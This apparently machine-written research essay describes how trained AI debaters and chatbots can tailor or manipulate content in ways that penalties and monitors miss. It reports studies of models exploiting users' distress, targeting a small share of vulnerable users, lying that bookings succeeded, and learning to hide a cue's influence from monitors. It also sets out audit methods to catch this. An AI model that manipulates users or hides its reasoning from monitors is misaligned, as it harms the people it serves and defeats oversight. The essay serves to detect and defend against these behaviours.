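For most debates, it seems best to start by letting debaters adapt their speeches to what the judge knows, because this keeps the explanation in the speech, where the opponent can answer it. Explaining the speech afterward is worth the extra step when comprehension scores show that some judges still misunderstand it.

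## Testing for adaptation that the safeguards miss

A debater that stays clear can still tailor its case in ways that neither safeguard prevents. An audience-invariance penalty lowers the reward only for the differences it measures. Suppose an extra claim about shops wins over the commercial judge 3 percentage points more often but incurs a 4-point penalty. Moving the paragraph about shops to the top of the speech gains 1 point and incurs no penalty, because the penalty doesn't measure order. Training will then remove the claim and keep the new order. This can happen without the debater trying to evade the penalty, since training reinforces whatever earns the most after the penalty.

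Raising the penalty weight doesn't help, because any weight times a measured difference of zero is still zero. It could even make things worse. If the claim about shops was enough to win the judge over, the order hardly mattered, but it may decide the verdict once the claim is gone.

### Where tailoring can remain

The table gives five forms of residual adaptation in speeches for closing the street.

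| Form | Commercial judge | Environmental judge | What an auditor can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis and order | Shops first and at length | Air first and at length | Position and word count of each claim |
| Choice of examples | A bakery with more customers | A school with cleaner air | Subject of each example |
| Tone | Confident about sales, cautious about air | The reverse | Confidence and warmth attached to each claim |
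| Omissions | No mention of lost parking | No mention of extra traffic on the ring road | Which weaknesses appear, from a list written in advance |
| Later replies | Every answer returns to sales | Every answer returns to pollution | All of the above, separately for each round |

Under the commit-first rule, mainly the last row matters.

Research on sales chatbots suggests that models can switch between such forms without training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a voucher instead of a larger refund. Some customers wrote that money was extremely tight, while a matched group wrote that money was not an issue. Others said they were anxious, lacked knowledge or had nobody to talk to. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to push the goal.

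The tactics varied with the customer. About 70% of the sentences that exploited distress offered emotional relief, while 72% to 77% of those that exploited money worries presented the cost as a saving or an investment. When the researchers told the models to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the open-source models no longer exploited distress more than they exploited calmness, but they kept exploiting money worries almost as much as before.

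### When a model stops mentioning the cue

BCT can make tailoring harder to notice. Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B on multiple-choice questions that came with someone else's argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult question set, using that cue and five others. In one of the other five, a black square marked the correct answers in earlier examples and then marked a wrong option in the test question.

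BCT made both models switch to the cued answer less often when the cue was the one used in training. But when a cue still changed the answer, the models became much less likely to mention it, both with the trained cue and, on average, with the other five. Training on two copies of the question without a cue had no such effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the change.

This is probably because BCT trains the model to copy answers given without the cue. Those answers can't mention the cue, so the training discourages the model from mentioning it as well as from following it. A debater might similarly stop writing "this judge cares about traders" in its reasoning, or stop addressing the judge as a friend of local business, but still put the shops first. An auditor who searched only for such remarks would overestimate how much the tailoring had fallen.

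Rate matching avoids copying the whole answer. The model writes N responses to each version of a prompt, and a classifier sets T to 1 if a response shows the chosen behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the share of responses to one version that show the behaviour, and p* the target share. Each response earns:

r = −(p − p*) × (T − p)

In the experiments, the behaviour was giving the cued answer, and p* was the rate at which the model gave that answer without the cue. Suppose the model gives it 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. A response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge, and neither depends on whether the response mentions the cue.

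Rate matching reduced cue following less than BCT did on the trained cue. On the other five cues, it did about as well as BCT for Llama and better for GPT OSS, where BCT brought no significant average improvement. The only cue with more than one turn attributed a wrong answer to the model and then asked it to explain its reasoning. BCT made GPT OSS worse on this cue, and a similar problem could arise in debates with several rounds.

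Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any of the other five cues, and these mentions were more frequent on average in GPT OSS's responses. But mentions of the trained cue were significantly less frequent in those responses, so rate matching can also hide a cue's influence. Imran and colleagues explain that if nearly every response that follows a cue also mentions it, a reward that discourages following the cue will discourage mentioning it too. Their count of mentions includes any text that would make no sense without the cue, so a monitor that didn't know what to look for would probably notice fewer.

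Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. But rate matching required the model to write 128 responses to each version of every question. With four judge profiles, that would be 512 speeches per question.

### Matching the traits of speeches

For a debater, the chosen behaviour could be any trait a classifier can recognise, such as mentioning the shops' sales. Suppose 80% of speeches to the commercial judge mention sales, compared with 30% of speeches to the environmental judge. If the target is the average, 55%, training will make the debater mention sales less often to the commercial judge and more often to the environmental one.

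Using the higher rate as the target would avoid this. A speech to the environmental judge would then score 0.35 for mentioning sales and −0.15 for leaving them out, while speeches to the commercial judge would score zero either way. The highest rate seems a sensible target for relevant points and caveats, and the lowest rate seems sensible for loaded terms. Neither target requires a speech written for a judge whose outlook is unknown.

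Some traits vary by degree, such as the share of a speech spent on shops. Matching the average across judges isn't enough, because a debater could spend half of every speech on shops for one judge and alternate between all and none for the other. Imran and colleagues describe an extension that sorts responses into bands and matches the proportion of responses in each band across judges.

Matching traits one at a time can also miss differences in how they combine. Suppose half the speeches to each judge mention the ten o'clock delivery limit and half say that later vans can unload round the corner. The commercial judge might always hear both points or neither, while the environmental judge always hears exactly one. The rates match, but only the commercial judge hears about the limit and the way around it in the same speech. A trainer could match the combinations instead, but ten yes-or-no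 traits have 1,024 combinations, and 128 speeches are too few to estimate how often each occurs.

Even if the list of traits is good, the debater can still tailor anything not on it, and the reward for winning encourages it to do so.

### Targeting 2% of users

An older experiment shows how selective such tailoring can become. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to please simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers reinforced the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the bottom sixteenth.

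In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling or drug use. Some users gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit, and others preferred sound advice. Notes on each user's character gave clues about which group they belonged to. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their habits while treating everyone else properly.

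In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the only hint was an arbitrary one, that exploitable users preferred red to blue. The model still learned to target people who liked red. In another experiment, nothing distinguished the users at first, so the model had to work out during the conversation who was exploitable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

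The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired with an assistant whose booking tool always failed. Without the filter, the assistant learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, but training on filtered data led it to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often missed this. A penalty on false claims could similarly lead a debater to emphasise facts selectively.

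Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. The therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data to training improved the scores of some harmful models but did little to reduce the harm.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) extended the work to 11 open models and a different training method. Half their simulated users were exploitable, so they did not retest the 2% result, but they again found models that exploited some users more than others. Larger models did this less in the therapy setting, where the prompt stated users' vulnerability (a correlation with size of −0.84), but more in two settings where models had to infer it from a user's writing (0.81 and 0.72). Further tests suggested that the therapist role and the absence of hints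 in users' writing both contributed to the lower rate among larger models in the therapy setting.

A capable debater could therefore ignore a plain label and still exploit a hint. Testing before training probably won't reveal this, because three Qwen models that treated both groups alike before training ended up exploiting them to very different degrees. All 11 models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the largest models.

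These users were simulated, but real feedback has exploitable patterns too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a commercial chatbot, reports that models trained to predict users' approval were unsuitable as a direct training reward. For example, users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. This does not show that the chatbot targeted particular users.

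Averages miss this kind of targeting because it barely changes them. Suppose a debater gives 98% of judges the same speech and wins half of those debates. For the other 2%, it writes a special speech that raises its win rate with them from 50% to 90%. Its overall win rate rises by only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 percentage points.

The penalty is also small. The special speech carries an average of 0.098 nats of information about the judge (−0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98), compared with 0.69 for two equally common judges. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the penalty is equivalent to losing about 0.5 percentage points of win rate. The debater still benefits from the targeting, which changes four in ten verdicts among the 2% of judges it targets.

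### Guessing the judge from the speech

An audit can begin by testing whether a classifier can guess a judge's profile from the speech written for that judge. The auditor has the finished debater write several speeches for each profile, on the same questions and sides, and trains the classifier on them. The auditor should test the classifier on new questions and, as with the penalty, compare outlooks only between judges with the same knowledge. The auditor also needs equal numbers of speeches for each profile, because otherwise a classifier that never guessed the 2% group would be right 98% of the time.

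The test needs a newly trained classifier, even if the penalty already used one. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race from a built-in classifier. The built-in classifier was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. A new classifier with the same design, trained afterwards on the same data, was right 56% of the time, and in another of their tests a new classifier reached 63%.

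The classifier should also read whole debates. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that a series of choices by an assistant can reveal information about its user that remains uncertain after a single reply.

A detector trained to spot tailored speeches would probably be more reliable than a general-purpose model, though the general-purpose model would be easier to use. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to separate sales pitches that exploited a customer's situation from other pitches. The best detector was right 79% of the time from the pitch alone and 83% when it also read the customer's message. General-purpose models averaged 62% at most. The trained detectors did worse on a kind of customer vulnerability missing from their training data, so an auditor should leave some forms of tailoring out of the training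 data and test how well the detector catches them.

If the classifier beats guessing, the speeches differ, but perhaps only in harmless wording. To check, the auditor can have another model paraphrase the speeches, then run the classifier again. If it still succeeds, the difference probably lies in the speeches' content or structure. When Jiang and colleagues tried this on the replies in their study, the detectors performed almost as well, even when the paraphrases avoided telltale phrases such as "given your".

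### Swapping speeches between judges

A second test is needed to find out whether the differences win votes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how those techniques affected people. According to Jiang and colleagues, that study of 10,101 participants found that the frequency of the techniques did not reliably predict their effect.

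In the swap test, some judges read the speech written for them and others read the speech written for a judge with a different outlook. Let W(c, e) be the win rate when an environmental judge reads the speech written for the commercial judge, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The advantage of a matching speech is:

A = ½ × [W(c, c) − W(e, c) + W(e, e) − W(c, e)]

Suppose the commercial speech is better and wins 5 points more with both judges. The first difference is then 5 and the second is −5, so A is zero. A is positive only if speeches do better, on average, with the judges they were written for.

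*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* applies similar reasoning to political advertisements. How well an advertisement matched the reader's personality predicted how persuasive the reader found it, even after the researchers controlled for the separate effects of the advertisement and the reader.

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a version of the swap test on people in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). GPT-4 wrote political messages based on either a participant's real attributes or false ones. Averaged over four issues, correctly targeted messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and wrongly targeted ones by 3.12, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on support for NATO, the figures were 5.62 and 0.96 (p < 0.001). An auditor should therefore report results by question as well as overall.

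Untargeted messages did even better on NATO, at 8.37 points. The swap test can find an advantage for tailoring even when tailoring is a poor strategy, because a speech written for the wrong judge may put people off. Adding a speech written without knowing the judge's outlook would show whether the advantage comes from tailoring winning votes or from the mismatched speech losing them.

The opponent's speeches have to stay the same during a swap. For later rounds, the auditor can pause the debate, generate the next reply under each profile, and show every version to both kinds of judge. Moving a reply from one debate to another would leave it answering points that nobody had made in the second debate.

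### New profiles, hints and the worst pair

Evaluators should repeat both tests with judges whose outlooks never appeared in training, such as one whose main concern is access for disabled drivers, and with indirect hints about the judge's opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes models that adapt to a stated opinion from models that guess an opinion from an identity label. For example, one profile might state that the judge opposes traffic restrictions, and another only that the judge runs a shop.

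A judge's question can also contain a hint. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that building opposing political assumptions into a question moved models' stances by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, while using contested terms moved them by 0.74. The questions with opposing assumptions also differed in other ways, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable.

Adaptation is awkward to test for in a debate because a debater should give different answers to different questions. One judge can ask how the shops will survive while another asks how much pollution the closure will prevent. Both then ask the same second question, such as how emergency vehicles will get through, and the auditor compares only those answers. If one answer returns to sales and the other to clean air, the debater is still responding to the hint in the first question.

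The report should give the result for the worst pair of profiles as well as the mean. With 32 profiles there are 496 pairs, and about 25 would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Picking the largest measured difference also exaggerates its size. The auditor can avoid both problems by finding the worst pair on half the questions and measuring it again on the other half.

### What a null result can show

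Suppose an auditor runs the swap test with 2,000 verdicts on speeches written for the judge who hears them and 2,000 on speeches written for a judge with another outlook. The results below are invented.

| Judge's main concern | Verdicts per condition | Wins with matching speech | Wins with swapped speech | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial freedom | 980 | 520 (53.1%) | 518 (52.9%) | 0.2 (−4.2 to 4.6) |
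| Environmental protection | 980 | 515 (52.6%) | 513 (52.3%) | 0.2 (−4.2 to 4.6) |
| Access for disabled drivers | 40 | 36 (90.0%) | 20 (50.0%) | 40.0 (21.9 to 58.1) |
| All judges | 2,000 | 1,071 (53.6%) | 1,051 (52.6%) | 1.0 (−2.1 to 4.1) |

The overall result is null because the interval includes zero. An average advantage of more than about 4 points is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Reliably detecting a true advantage of 1 point would take about 39,000 verdicts per condition.

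The third row shows a large effect that is not visible in the average. The auditor found it only by including these judges and reporting their results separately. With ten verdicts per condition instead of 40, even this difference would be uncertain.

Auditors learn more by deciding in advance how large an advantage is acceptable, then checking whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 2 percentage points and the measured advantage is exactly zero, this takes about 4,800 verdicts per condition. The same limit should apply to each group of judges, so rare groups are hard to test unless the auditor recruits more judges from them than usual.

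A null result also doesn't show whether the speeches are good. Uniform hedging would pass both tests, and so would a false claim that appeals equally to every judge. If all the judges in the audit are copies of one model playing different roles, they may share preferences that real judges don't have. A debater could also behave differently if it detects the audit, so the test prompts should resemble those in real debates.

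The two tests can disagree. If the classifier identifies the judge but swapping the speeches makes no difference, the debater may be tailoring without benefit, and the same habit could win votes from other judges. If swapping does make a difference but the classifier does no better than guessing, the auditor should repeat the swap on new questions. A second positive result would mean the classifier is missing something the judges respond to.
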